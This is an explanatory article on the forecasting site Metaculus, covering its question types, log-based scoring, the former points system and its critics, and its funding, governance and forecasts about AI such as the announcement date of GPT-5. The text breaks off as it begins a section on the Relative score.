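# Metaculus and its forecasts about artificial intelligence

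## What Metaculus is and how a forecast on it works

Metaculus is a website, launched in 2015, where people give probabilities for future events and build a track record of accuracy. Its main subjects are science, technology, health, geopolitics, effective altruism (a movement concerned with how to do the most good) and artificial intelligence (AI). Journalists and researchers often quote its forecasts of when general AI will arrive. Every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide its answer. While a question is open, Metaculus combines the forecasts on it into one figure, the Community Prediction, which is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Once the answer is clear, staff record it and each forecaster receives a score.

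Forecasters on Metaculus stake their reputation but no money. Good forecasters can win cash prizes in some of the site's competitions.

The argument for combining forecasts is that people have different information and biases, so many of their errors cancel. Metaculus says this works only if the whole group isn't biased in the same way. It also cites work by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, in which combined forecasts about geopolitics beat those of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. It is harder to establish whether a group forecasting AI avoids a shared bias, since many of its members may have read the same material and hold the same assumptions.

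### The types of question

A Metaculus question has a right answer, unlike an opinion poll, and forecasters say what they expect rather than what they would like. The form of the answer determines what a forecaster enters. The examples below are from Metaculus.

| Type | Possible answers | What the forecaster states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Yes or No | One probability | Whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021 |
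| Multiple choice | Exactly one option from a list | A probability for each option, adding up to 100% | Which of several scenarios for advanced AI will come first |
| Numeric | Any value on a scale | A probability distribution over the values | US jobless claims in July 2021 |
| Discrete | One of a set of separate values, usually whole numbers | A probability for each value | Days of rain in New York City in June |
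| Date | A point in time | A probability distribution over dates | The next international health emergency declared by the World Health Organization |

Numeric, discrete and date questions have a range, and each end of the range is either closed or open. A question about a vote share with a range from 0 to 100 has closed ends, because no result can fall outside it. If the range runs from 30 to 70, the ends must be open, and forecasters can put probability on "below 30" or "above 70".

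Most of the well-known AI questions on Metaculus ask for a date, so it helps to see what a distribution over dates looks like. Suppose a question asks when a company will release its next AI model. The range runs from January 2027 to the end of 2029, with an open upper end. One forecaster might hold these beliefs:

| Release falls in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | 10% | 10% |
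| Second half of 2027 | 15% | 25% |
| First half of 2028 | 25% | 50% |
| Second half of 2028 | 25% | 75% |
| 2029 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2029 | 10% | 100% |

The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50%, here the end of June 2028. The forecaster thinks a release is as likely before that date as after it. The quartiles are the dates at which the running total reaches 25% and 75%, here the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Metaculus prints them in brackets after the median, and half of the probability lies outside that range. The same table also gives the probabilities for binary questions, such as whether a release will happen before 2028 (25%) or before 2030 (90%).

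On the site, forecasters use sliders to draw a smooth curve instead of filling in a table. One slider moves the peak and others change the shape. A forecaster who sees two distinct possibilities, such as a release soon or a long delay, can add more curves, up to five in total, and give each a weight.

Readers easily forget the distribution behind the headline date. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, told Collier in an interview in *Behind the scenes* (2026) that nobody can read "58%" without thinking of a probability, whereas a month and a year can look like a plain fact.

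The median also doesn't show how far the tail stretches. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* discusses a question about how many people monkeypox would infect in 2022. The Community Prediction, a median, was about 248,000 infections. The mean of the same distribution was about 1,729,000, seven times as many, because forecasters had given small chances to very large outbreaks. The mean is arguably more important for someone planning a health response. For dates, the post still treats the tails as important but agrees with a reader that the median is the better headline. One reason is that a mean can't be calculated from the table above, which puts 10% of the probability "after 2029", and that could mean 2030 or 2130.

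Metaculus also has two formats that combine questions. A question group puts related questions on one page and treats each separately, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) used one to ask about open-source AI at the frontier, with a separate question for each year. The 2024 question resolved No, the 2025 question resolved Yes, and Metaculus annulled the 2026 question. In a conditional pair, forecasters estimate the probability of one event if another happens, and its probability if the other does not. Metaculus annuls the half whose condition is not met and scores only the other half.

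### One question from opening to resolution

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) is a date question about when the company behind ChatGPT would announce the successor to its GPT-4 model. The user H559 wrote it, and it opened on 15 March 2023. The planned close date, after which nobody can change a forecast, was 14 May 2026. The range of dates ended a day later, but its upper end was open, so forecasters could also assign probability to later dates.

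Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, because the first few forecasts could pull later ones towards them. On the GPT-5 question, this hidden period seems to have lasted one day.

After that, the forecast stands, though its owner can revise, reaffirm or withdraw it at any time before the question closes. Metaculus now also withdraws forecasts automatically, after a reminder by email. By default, this happens once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update, which is about 116 days on a question planned to run as long as the GPT-5 one.

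The combined figure also changes when forecasters join or withdraw. Metaculus gives the example of an imaginary five-day question. Alex predicts 80% on all five days, Bailey predicts 60% and withdraws at the end of the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day and predicts 20%. The Community Prediction is 70% on the first day, 60% on the next two and 50% on the last two, a fall of twenty percentage points even though none of the three changed their prediction. One person matters far less among hundreds of forecasters, but a shift in a Metaculus graph can still come from a change in who is forecasting as well as from new evidence.

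A conditional question from Metaculus (2023) shows earlier opinion on GPT-5. It made the date conditional on the introduction of legislation limiting large language models, the kind of AI GPT-5 is. When that question closed on 1 January 2024, the median was 22 January 2025. The quartiles were 15 June 2024 and 30 August 2025, more than fourteen months apart, and forecasters gave a 10.8% chance to dates after 15 May 2026. Because of the condition, these figures may differ from the main question's at the time. The last median on the main question was 14 August 2025, with quartiles of 30 July and 12 September, about six weeks apart. The chance of a date beyond the range had fallen to 2.4%.

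OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and they entered that date as the answer. By then 1,229 people had forecast, and the page had 139 comments. A binary question on the same event, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), resolved Yes a day later. Its Community Prediction was 99.9%, the highest probability Metaculus accepts.

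A median only a week off is less impressive when it is the last one on a question that had been open for more than two years. On the conditional question, the median at the start of 2024 was more than six months too early. The scores average performance over the whole time the question was open. The Community Prediction's Baseline score was 7.0, only slightly better than the 0 it would have earned by spreading probability evenly over all the dates. The best possible score was 183. Its Peer score, which compares it with the individual forecasters, was 59.2, meaning that it did much better than the typical forecaster.

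Forecasts on other date questions have been less accurate. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked about the olympiad in informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. Only 41 people forecast, and their median was 28 November 2025. The question resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier.

Some questions never get an answer. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts stay too unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question turns out to be faulty. Nobody receives a score in either case.

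### The log score

A score is based on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The simplest rule would be to use that probability as the score, so someone who said 80% would get 0.8 if the answer is Yes and 0.2 if it is No. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of a die to show why this rule fails.

Three forecasters are asked for the probability that a fair die will land on six. The true chance is one in six, about 17%, and they answer 5%, 17% and 30%. The table shows what each would score under the naive rule and under the log score, which is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

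| | States 5% | States 17% | States 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive score if no six (five rolls in six) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Naive score if six (one roll in six) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| **Naive average** | **0.80** | **0.72** | **0.63** |
| Log score if no six | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.36 |
| Log score if six | −3.00 | −1.77 | −1.20 |
| **Log average** | **−0.54** | **−0.45** | **−0.50** |

(Metaculus prints −0.37 and −0.51 in the last column. The logarithm of 0.7 is −0.357, which gives the slightly different figures here.)

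Higher scores are better in both halves of the table. Under the naive rule, the forecaster who says 5% scores higher than the one who states the true chance, but under the log score the truthful forecaster scores highest.

Algebra shows why the die example came out as it did. Let q be the probability a forecaster believes and p the probability the forecaster states. Under the naive rule, the expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. A forecaster whose belief is below 50% does best to say 0%, and one whose belief is above 50% does best to say 100%. In the die example, saying 0% would average 0.83, which is more than saying 5% would. The expected log score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), a curve with slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is zero only where p equals q, and the curve has its single peak there, so a forecaster does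 best to state the probability they believe.

A scoring rule with this feature is called proper. Forecasters get the best score on average only by stating their true beliefs. All Metaculus scores derive from the log score. Without a proper rule, the Community Prediction would be hard to interpret, because forecasters would have a reason to enter numbers they did not believe. On any single roll that is not a six, though, the person who said 5% still beats the person who said 17%, so a score on one question is weak evidence of skill.

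The log score penalizes overconfidence heavily. In an example from Metaculus, a forecast of 99.9% scores 0.009 higher than a forecast of 99% if the event happens, and 2.3 lower if it doesn't. Moving from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises a forecaster's average score only if they are wrong less than about once in 250 such cases. A forecast of 0% on something that then happened would score minus infinity, and Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on binary questions.

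For questions about dates, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true date, because the probability of any exact instant is zero. A tall, narrow curve scores well if it is in the right place and badly if it isn't. To prevent extreme losses, Metaculus adds an even layer of height 0.01 under every curve. If the answer falls beyond an open end of the range, Metaculus scores the probability that the forecaster assigned to dates beyond that end, as on a binary question.

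Forecasts change, so the score is an average over time, with each forecast weighted by how long it stood. Time before a person's first forecast counts as 0, and so does any time between an early resolution and the planned close date. The GPT-5 question resolved about nine months early, so the zeros after resolution made up roughly a quarter of everybody's average. They made up about 96% on the olympiad question, which was planned to close at the end of 2079.

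A proper score requires this, even though it looks unfair to people who were right. Suppose a question runs for ten days, and the event has a 50% chance of happening at the end of the first day and otherwise never will. An average that stopped at the resolution would make the first day's forecast the entire score if the event happened, but only a tenth of the score if it did not. A forecaster who believed 50% would then get the best expected score by forecasting 91% on the first day. With the zeros included, the first day counts for a tenth either way, so the best forecast is 50%.

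The plain log score is never above zero for binary and multiple choice questions, and Metaculus found that users did not like this. Users would also score best by not forecasting, since time without a forecast counts as 0. Metaculus therefore converts the log score into two scores that can be positive. The Baseline score compares a forecast with an even spread of probability, and the Peer score compares it with other people's forecasts.

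### Reputation in place of money

In a prediction market, people trade shares in an outcome. A share might pay one dollar if a certain AI model comes out this year and nothing if it does not. If the share sells for 60 cents, the market's forecast is in effect 60%. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% buys, someone who thinks it is 40% sells, and their trades move the price. The more money a person commits, the further they can move it. On Metaculus, someone who thinks the chance is 80% just enters 80% and has no way to give that forecast extra weight.

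Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, defended this arrangement in *Why I Reject the Comparison of Metaculus to Prediction Markets* (2023). Dempsey argued that traders want profit, which can conflict with accuracy because large sums give them a reason to manipulate the outcome instead of predicting it. In Dempsey's account, one trader's gain is another's loss, while Metaculus rewards accuracy over many questions and its forecasters mostly cooperate. Dempsey also cited research in which forecasting platforms had outperformed markets.

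Entropic Thoughts' *First Impressions of Metaculus*, by a blogger who had expected to prefer markets, describes three drawbacks of prediction markets. A trader who knows something useful loses money by sharing it. A trader of ordinary means can push the price in the right direction, but usually not all the way to the probability they believe in. And someone who agrees with the current price has no reason to trade, whereas on Metaculus that person can still add a forecast. The blogger was less sure why people forecast honestly with nothing of value at risk, and suggested that pride in a good track record is much of the reason. The proper scoring rule is surely part of the answer too, since a dishonest forecast damages that record on average.

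Dempsey's account of cooperation fits tournaments with prize pools less well than other parts of the site. Forecasters in these tournaments divide a fixed sum according to how well each of them did, so someone who posts a decisive fact in the comments helps rivals. Metaculus partly offsets this by sometimes awarding prizes for valuable comments.

The main objection is that forecasters don't bet money. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a friend of its author who found the site hard to take seriously because "you can't size your bets". The friend was confident that Tether, a cryptocurrency, would not collapse in 2021, and thought the displayed probability was far too high. In a market, the friend could have bet heavily against a collapse. On Metaculus, a guess counts as much as an informed forecast. If nine people who know little about a question say 50% and one expert says 5%, the median is 50%,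 and it would still be 50% if the expert had said 1%. The expert will probably get a better score later, but that doesn't help a reader who needs the forecast today.

The objection is correct about how the median works. Metaculus used to publish a second combined forecast that gave more weight to people with good track records, but it retired that figure in November 2024. The median limits the expert's influence, but it also limits the influence of someone who enters 99% for fun. In a market, the size of a bet depends on the trader's wealth and boldness as well as knowledge, so a rich gambler can outweigh several careful traders, at least for a time. The expert on Metaculus can also influence the median by explaining their reasoning in the comments and persuading the other nine forecasters.

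There is little evidence on whether Metaculus or the prediction markets give better forecasts. Schwarz, a former Metaculus insider who now runs a different forecasting company, told Collier that Metaculus is probably more accurate, but that the available data could not prove it. Metaculus tends to have hard scientific questions and the markets easy ones, so a raw comparison of accuracy mostly measures the difficulty of the questions. Schwarz considered questions about the future of AI among the hardest of all, with even the best forecasters doing not much better than chance. He also thought Metaculus reacted to news much more slowly than the markets.

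## Who founded, funds and runs Metaculus

Metaculus is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright launched it in 2015, and Deger Turan became its chief executive in 2024. Its largest known source of money is a series of grants from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Metaculus also sells forecasting services to other organisations.

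### Founders and chief executives

Metaculus credits the original idea to Aguirre and Laughlin. Laughlin is an expert in predictions on very different timescales, from millisecond high-frequency trading to the long-term stability of the solar system. The site's name comes from the Mentaculus, a fictional probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

In 2014, a year before Metaculus started, Aguirre also helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to make powerful technologies such as AI safer and more beneficial. This connection probably explains the site's early interest in AI.

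By 2022 the founders had handed the chief executive role to Gaia Dempsey. Dempsey had spent more than a year with the team, first as an adviser and then as the main force behind its pandemic project. The founder who announced the appointment stayed on as president of the board and expected the other founders to remain closely involved.

In 2022, under Dempsey, Metaculus advertised for a chief of staff, a chief technology officer, a lead for AI forecasting and two people to work on its forecasting programmes. Lawrence Phillips, already a senior machine learning engineer at Metaculus, became the AI lead. By September he was looking for two analysts and an engineer for a team that would work only on AI. Dan Schwarz, then the new chief technology officer, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Metaculus was "well funded by Open Philanthropy" and was hiring junior staff for the first time.

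Before joining Metaculus, Turan was president of the AI Objectives Institute, which built a tool to help officials hear from under-resourced communities, according to *Vehbi Deger Turan*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists. Turan had earlier founded Cerebra Technologies, which forecast shifts in opinion and consumer demand for governments, hedge funds and retailers. Turan was still chief executive of Metaculus in May 2026, when Frazier and Turan (2026) discussed, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, the site's forecasts of how AI could change the labour market.

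### What a public benefit corporation has to do

In September 2022, Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, which in American law is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Schwarz mentioned that staff were getting equity in the company as part of their pay.

The charter commits Metaculus to helping forecasters and forecasting researchers learn and develop, informing the decisions of organisations that serve the public good, and giving the public more access to forecasts that matter to them. Metaculus promised to report on these commitments every year.

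The commitments are broad enough to cover almost anything a forecasting website might do. None of them sets a standard of accuracy or limits what a funder may ask for. Forecasters and readers have few legal ways to hold the company to its purpose, because American law mostly leaves that to shareholders. But the company's legal form protects directors who turn down a profitable project because it would harm the public purpose.

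### The grants

Open Philanthropy made three grants for the general development of Metaculus. Much of the money it directed came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures lists the same three grants in its own database, so adding the two databases together would count the money twice.

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Improving the platform and the services Metaculus offers |
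| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Improving the platform |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Improving the platform |

Open Philanthropy also funded AI tournaments through two smaller awards, a $100,000 contract and, later, $532,400 to compare language models with human forecasters. Including these, its listed awards to Metaculus total $11,882,400, about 95% of which was general support. The list predates the funder's change of name and includes no general support grant after April 2024.

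Open Philanthropy wanted the forecasts partly for its own use. According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, it expected the 2022 grant to give itself, its grantees and many others better tools for planning, and it named extreme risks from AI and from synthetic pathogens as examples. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* gives similar reasons for the next grant. In *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, Open Philanthropy again hoped for more accurate forecasts on AI and biosecurity, and also cited the site's strong track record.

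This funding became less certain in 2026, when Coefficient Giving wound down its Forecasting Fund, which had its own budget and staff for such projects. The fund's *Request for Proposals* had offered $8–10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. On 25 February, less than three weeks after applications closed, Coefficient Giving added a notice that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer proposals than planned. It lists the fund as inactive from 30 March but continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

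Metaculus can therefore still apply, but its application would now compete for an AI budget instead of a forecasting budget. A grantmaker with an AI budget is more likely to compare it with AI safety research or AI policy work than with other forecasting projects. This could make it easier for Metaculus to raise money for AI questions than for the upkeep of the whole site. Its legal form may also be a slight handicap, because Coefficient Giving preferred nonprofits in the request for proposals and held for-profit applicants to a higher bar, although that rule applied only to that round.

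### Paid services

In autumn 2026 Metaculus was advertising that it could run a tournament for an organisation, set up a private copy of the platform for it, or supply Pro Forecasters, people with strong forecasting records whom Metaculus pays to work on particular projects.

One such project was with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Metaculus held a public tournament on respiratory diseases for the 2024–25 season, and eight Pro Forecasters gave the agency regular forecasts with detailed analysis (Metaculus, 2025). The CDC then included combined probabilities in its season outlook for the first time.

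The hedge fund Bridgewater ran a forecasting contest with Metaculus partly to find talented people, and several of the best performers received job offers. The second contest offered $25,000 in prizes and opened in early 2025 with more than 17,000 people registered from over 100 countries. Metaculus calls organisations like Bridgewater partners, and some may pay nothing.

Metaculus advertised for a head of consulting who would close deals with prospective clients, manage the projects and build "a sustainable revenue stream". It reported growing demand from governments, think tanks, companies and non-governmental organisations. The new head could expect to make a first hire within months, so the consulting team was evidently still small.

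More paying clients would make Metaculus less dependent on one grantmaker. It would also face new pressures, because a client chooses the subject and may want the results kept private. A private copy of the platform can help a government department make a decision, but it does little to fulfill the charter's promise of public access to forecasts.

### The 2024 rewrite and the open code

Soon after Turan took over, Metaculus rewrote its entire website and made the code open source, so anyone can read, copy and adapt it. Writing for Metaculus in *Predictions as Public Works Project*, Sylvain Chevalier explained that the old code dated from the site's early years. Staff wanted to try out new features quickly and let other people build on their work.

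Chevalier argued more broadly that good forecasts don't lead to good decisions by themselves. A forecast must be trustworthy, newcomers must know what to do with a figure such as 75%, and the question must be one whose answer would change somebody's mind. Chevalier conceded that Metaculus was "too nerdy for many people".

One of the experiments that followed was the index, which combines many precise questions into a single measure of something vague. Each question has a weight and a direction, which determines whether a rise in its forecast raises or lowers the index. Metaculus's first index was about the world's readiness for general AI.

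By early 2025 a third of code contributors came from outside the company. A dozen organisations had made their own copies of the code, and others were asking about running the software themselves. Metaculus rewards significant contributions with a hoodie. It also pays outsiders who report security flaws, and set the bounties at $200 to $2,000 from September 2024.

The main benefit for readers of the forecasts is that outsiders can check whether the program that calculates the scores follows the published formulas. The code is less useful for checking human decisions, such as which questions to ask and how to judge their outcomes. Someone who lost faith in Metaculus could use the code to open a rival site, but would have to attract forecasters and build a track record from scratch.

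### Who decides what

The board oversees the company, and the chief executive and staff run it. Staff write many of the questions, and any user can propose one. Metaculus appoints moderators, who choose among the proposals and edit them. Proposals outside the site's main subjects may wait longer, especially if they need a lot of editing. Once forecasting on a question has begun, only administrators can change its text.

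A tournament's partner organisation usually has a say in its theme. Metaculus has also given up some control in its Communities, which are volunteer-run sections of the site dedicated to a topic, an organisation or a person. The volunteers can open questions there more easily than on the main site. There were 40 Communities in early 2025, most of them unlisted because they served small groups such as university courses.

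Forecasters can propose questions and use the comments to object to a question's wording, but people whom Metaculus employs or appoints make the final decisions on the main site.

### Independence from funders

A funder can't easily buy a forecast on Metaculus. The Community Prediction combines many people's forecasts, and the scoring rule gives each of them a reason to be honest. A false resolution would be hard to hide, because the criteria are public and the forecasters who lost points would complain. Funders can have more influence over which subjects get attention, since their money pays for staff time and prizes.

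Such influence is hard to detect, as the events of 2022 show. In May, Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to Metaculus, with extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens in mind. In September, Dempsey named AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change as Metaculus's four areas of focus. The grant may have affected that choice. But one of the company's founders had helped start an institute concerned with AI eight years earlier, so Metaculus had reason to be interested in AI without the grant, and it may have agreed with the funder from the beginning.

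Critics worry about this kind of agreement more than about direct pressure. Coefficient Giving is closely linked to effective altruism, which Metaculus lists among its main subjects, and some people have worked with both Metaculus and effective altruist organizations. One Pro Forecaster listed on Metaculus's site, who specializes in AI among other subjects, co-founded Rethink Priorities, which researches the most effective ways to do good. Another worked on choosing between causes as a research fellow at Coefficient Giving.

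Forecasters' donations are weaker evidence of a link to effective altruism. Metaculus reported that forecasters gave $21,966 of their prize money to funds and organisations aligned with the movement between January 2023 and August 2025. The most popular included the Long-Term Future Fund and the charity evaluator GiveWell. The sum is small for that period, and Metaculus passes on winnings only to organisations on its own list, so the recipients partly reflect that list.

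The community has also become more varied. The Bridgewater contest drew 17,000 registrants, and thousands of Brazilians joined in early 2025, when Metaculus launched its first tournament in Portuguese. But some newcomers may never forecast on AI, so judging whether the AI forecasters share an outlook would require knowing who they are.

The overlap could also improve the forecasts. People who have followed the arguments about AI for years should know more about it than a random sample of the public, and Coefficient Giving gains nothing from wrong numbers if it uses them to plan its own grants. But people in these circles may share a mistake, such as expecting general AI too early. Scores would reveal the mistake quickly on questions that resolve within a year, but might take decades to reveal it on a question about general AI. In the meantime, an early forecast date would seem to confirm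 that the funder was right to give AI so much money.

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), an essay by a former top-ranked user of the prediction market Manifold, also criticizes the shared culture, arguing that it keeps forecasting funded whether or not it is useful. The author estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and names Metaculus among the recipients. In the author's view, forecasting has become a custom of the movement that people enjoy because it feels productive, and nobody can point to decisions it has clearly improved. In malaria prevention, by contrast, the author says donors can count the lives saved.

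Several people who work in forecasting replied, some with an interest in the outcome. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has itself received large grants, answered that much of the institute's influence on governments and AI companies is confidential. The chief executive thought a fairer comparison was with organisations that publish data for everyone, such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also widespread and hard to measure. The chief executive also criticised sites like Metaculus, saying that they seldom attract the experts whom policymakers trust and that officials can't easily cite their forecasts in government reports. The CDC outlook is one exception.

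A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, thought forecasting had more prestige among effective altruists than the evidence justified, but that it was too soon to call it a failure. The grantmaker saw little value in paying for ever more precise forecasts, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. They thought forecasting was more useful for the discipline of writing clear questions and for bringing disagreements into the open.

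The Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organisations, corrected the essay's claim that it had received millions in funding. Its representative agreed that forecasting had probably had too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things, platforms and research. The representative still wanted donors to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep Metaculus going as a public source of information. The smallest of Open Philanthropy's three general grants was $2.75 million.

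## The points system used until 2023

Until November 2023, Metaculus ranked its forecasters by Metaculus points. Forecasters earned points both for being accurate and for being more accurate than others. Metaculus added up each forecaster's points from all questions, so answering more questions usually meant a higher rank. Everyone who forecast on AI before that date had these incentives. Tournaments with prize money used a separate measure, the Relative score.

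### The formula

On a binary question, a forecast earned points at any given moment according to this formula:

a(N) × L + b(N) × B

N is the number of people who have forecast on the question. L compares the forecast with a forecast of 50%, and B treats it as a bet against every other forecaster. The coefficients determine how much each of them counts:

a(N) = 45 + 15 log2(1 + N/30)

b(N) = 30 log2(1 + N/30)

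L is a log score relative to a forecast of 50%. If p is the stated probability, L is log2(p/0.5) when the event happens and log2((1 − p)/0.5) when it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0 either way, and complete certainty in the right answer would score 1.

Suppose 120 people have forecast, and one of them says 80%. Since log2(1 + 120/30) is about 2.32, a(N) is about 80. If the event happens, L is log2(1.6), or about 0.68, and this part of the forecaster's score is about 54 points. If it doesn't happen, L is about −1.32 and this part is about −106 points.

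Both coefficients grow with the crowd:

| Forecasters | a(N) | b(N) | Points from L for a correct 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 41 |
| 90 | 75 | 60 | 51 |
| 120 | 80 | 70 | 54 |
| 210 | 90 | 90 | 61 |
| 930 | 120 | 150 | 81 |

The betting coefficient started near zero and grew twice as fast as the other coefficient as the number of forecasters rose. On a question with few forecasters, almost all the points came from doing better than a forecast of 50%. Above 210 forecasters, the betting coefficient was the larger of the two.

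Metaculus averaged points over the planned life of the question, as it does with today's scores. N was the number of forecasters at each moment, so a forecaster could earn more points per day from an unchanged forecast as more people forecast on the question.

Until May 2022, Metaculus also awarded a bonus when a question closed, worth half the points of the forecast standing at that time. It then dropped the bonus and multiplied all points by 1.5 instead. The coefficients above probably include this increase, because dividing 45, 15 and 30 by 1.5 gives the rounder numbers 30, 10 and 20. Forecasters who earned points at a steady rate throughout a question got the same total as before, but those who joined in the last hour, when the answer was often obvious, lost the bonus and got almost nothing.

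### The bet against everyone else

An old scoring page from Metaculus lists the designers' goals. The rule had to be proper. A community that was right should gain points on average. A forecaster who was right when everyone else was wrong should gain a lot, while one who went along with a strong consensus should gain little. A single wild forecast should not change everyone's score much. L rewarded a whole community for being right, and the betting term was meant to reward disagreement.

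In each bet, the other person's probability, c, sets the odds. A forecaster whose probability is higher than c bets on the event, winning 1 − c if it happens and losing c if it doesn't. A forecaster whose probability is lower than c bets against the event, losing 1 − c if it happens and winning c if it doesn't. If the two probabilities are equal, there is no bet.

The bet is proper because someone who believes the probability is q expects to gain q − c by betting on the event and c − q by betting against it, so they do best to bet on the event when q is above c and against it when q is below. The distance between two forecasts doesn't affect a single bet. Against an opponent at 50%, a forecast of 51% wins as much as one of 99%. The exact number matters only because a forecaster bets against many people at once, and the number determines which side they take against each of them.

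B is based on the average result of all these bets. Metaculus gives it a range of −2 to 2, which suggests that it doubled the average, since a single bet can't win or lose more than 1. On that reading, these are the betting points for an 80% forecast on the question with 120 forecasters:

| Everyone else says | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +111 | −28 |
| 50% | +70 | −70 |
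| 70% | +42 | −98 |

The 80% forecast can earn the most points when the others think the event unlikely. If everyone else forecasts 50% and the event happens, the forecaster earns about 124 points, 54 from L and 70 from the bet.

Forecasters in a real crowd disagree, and to save computing time Metaculus replaced the list of their forecasts with a smooth curve fitted to them, a beta distribution. The details may have changed over the years, because the old scoring page has N/20 where the later formula has N/30, and gives a different betting function as the one the site used.

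### Points for being wrong

Bets on Metaculus created points, whereas in an ordinary bet one side wins what the other loses. Suppose one forecaster says 80% and another says 40%, and each bets at the odds set by the other's forecast. If the event happens, the first wins 0.6 and the second loses 0.2. If it doesn't happen, the first loses 0.4 and the second wins 0.8. The pair gains 0.4 in both cases, which is the difference between their forecasts.

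This meant that someone in the middle of a divided crowd could gain points whatever happened. Suppose half of the 120 forecasters say 30%, half say 70%, and a newcomer says 50%. Whether or not the event happens, the newcomer wins 0.7 against one half and loses 0.3 against the other. The average is 0.2 and B is 0.4, so the bets add about 28 points. L is zero, so the newcomer's total is also about 28. If the two halves say 20% and 60%, a newcomer at 40% gets about 49 points if the event doesn't happen and about 2 if it does.

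A public argument about these free points began in early 2021. According to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had considered using Metaculus forecasts in a weekly coronavirus roundup but was put off by the scoring. Ross Rheingans-Yoo set out the problem in detail. Both accepted that the scoring rule was proper, but complained that a proper rule only determines the best number to enter, not whether to forecast at all or how much work to do first. Forecasters collecting points had a reason to answer every question, whereas traders on a prediction market have to beat other traders to make money and so have a reason to avoid questions they know nothing about.

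*Mantic Monday* went further, claiming that someone who spent a second picking a random number on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who researched one question for an hour. This was an exaggeration if "random" is taken literally, because on a question with 120 forecasters, a random number between 1% and 99% would lose about 31 points on average through L, usually more than the bets would return. Forecasters could gain points by copying the crowd instead.

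Sempere and Lawsen examined this strategy in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021). One of them, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, judged that someone who entered the community median on every question "with no thought" could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of the site's ten highest-ranked forecasters had done worse per question than the Community Prediction, on both binary and continuous questions.

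### The defence of points

Anthony Aguirre, one of the founders, replied to the critics in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (2021), which described the system's benefits and shortcomings and promised ideas for changes in a later post. *Mantic Monday* summarised his argument: Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, and they make more if they gain a few points on average from each one. Forecasters could gain many more points by being right, so they still had a reason to try.

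Aguirre's side also argued that people who wanted points without effort didn't make the median less accurate, because their best strategy was to enter the existing median, which left it unchanged. But this made the forecast look more certain than it was, as if a thousand people had reached the same number independently. Metaculus was working on ways to prevent that.

Sempere and Lawsen pointed out that people who copy the median to collect points are unlikely to update their forecasts when news arrives. These old forecasts then keep the combined figure near its earlier value while better-informed forecasters try to move it. This could matter a great deal on AI questions that stay open for years, although the Community Prediction reduces the problem by giving recent forecasts more weight.

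Sempere and Lawsen did not think the incentive was all bad. Copying soon becomes boring if the only reward is personal satisfaction. Newcomers who start from the median and adjust it slightly may improve it, and making so many forecasts could help them get better quickly. An earlier forum post by Sempere and a co-author suggested that a vague objective, such as Metaculus points, might be harder to exploit. But the vagueness also made the score hard for readers to use.

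### Why Metaculus replaced points

In its 2023 explanation of the change, Metaculus said that combining two comparisons and weighting them by the number of forecasters had made points "much harder to understand, use, and interpret". A score of 28, for example, could mean either that a forecaster had copied the median of a divided crowd or that they had joined 30 people who all said 69% and were right.

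Points also made it hard to compare people. A forecaster who averaged 30 points on 1,000 questions had 30,000, while one who averaged 60 points on 100 questions had only 6,000. The second might have been the better forecaster, or might just have chosen popular questions, which gave more points for the same forecast. Metaculus wanted a way to recognise people who studied a few questions closely, as well as those who answered many.

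Metaculus therefore split the two comparisons into separate scores, the Baseline score and the Peer score. It credited the idea behind the Peer score to Nuño Sempere, one of the critics. A new ranking based on total Baseline scores kept the feature that defenders of points had valued most, which was that people could raise their score by sharing more accurate forecasts. In its announcement, Metaculus called this feature one of the most appealing properties of points. It still publishes the old points rankings.

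### The Relative score and tournament prizes

The Relative score compares a forecast with the median of all the other forecasts on the question:

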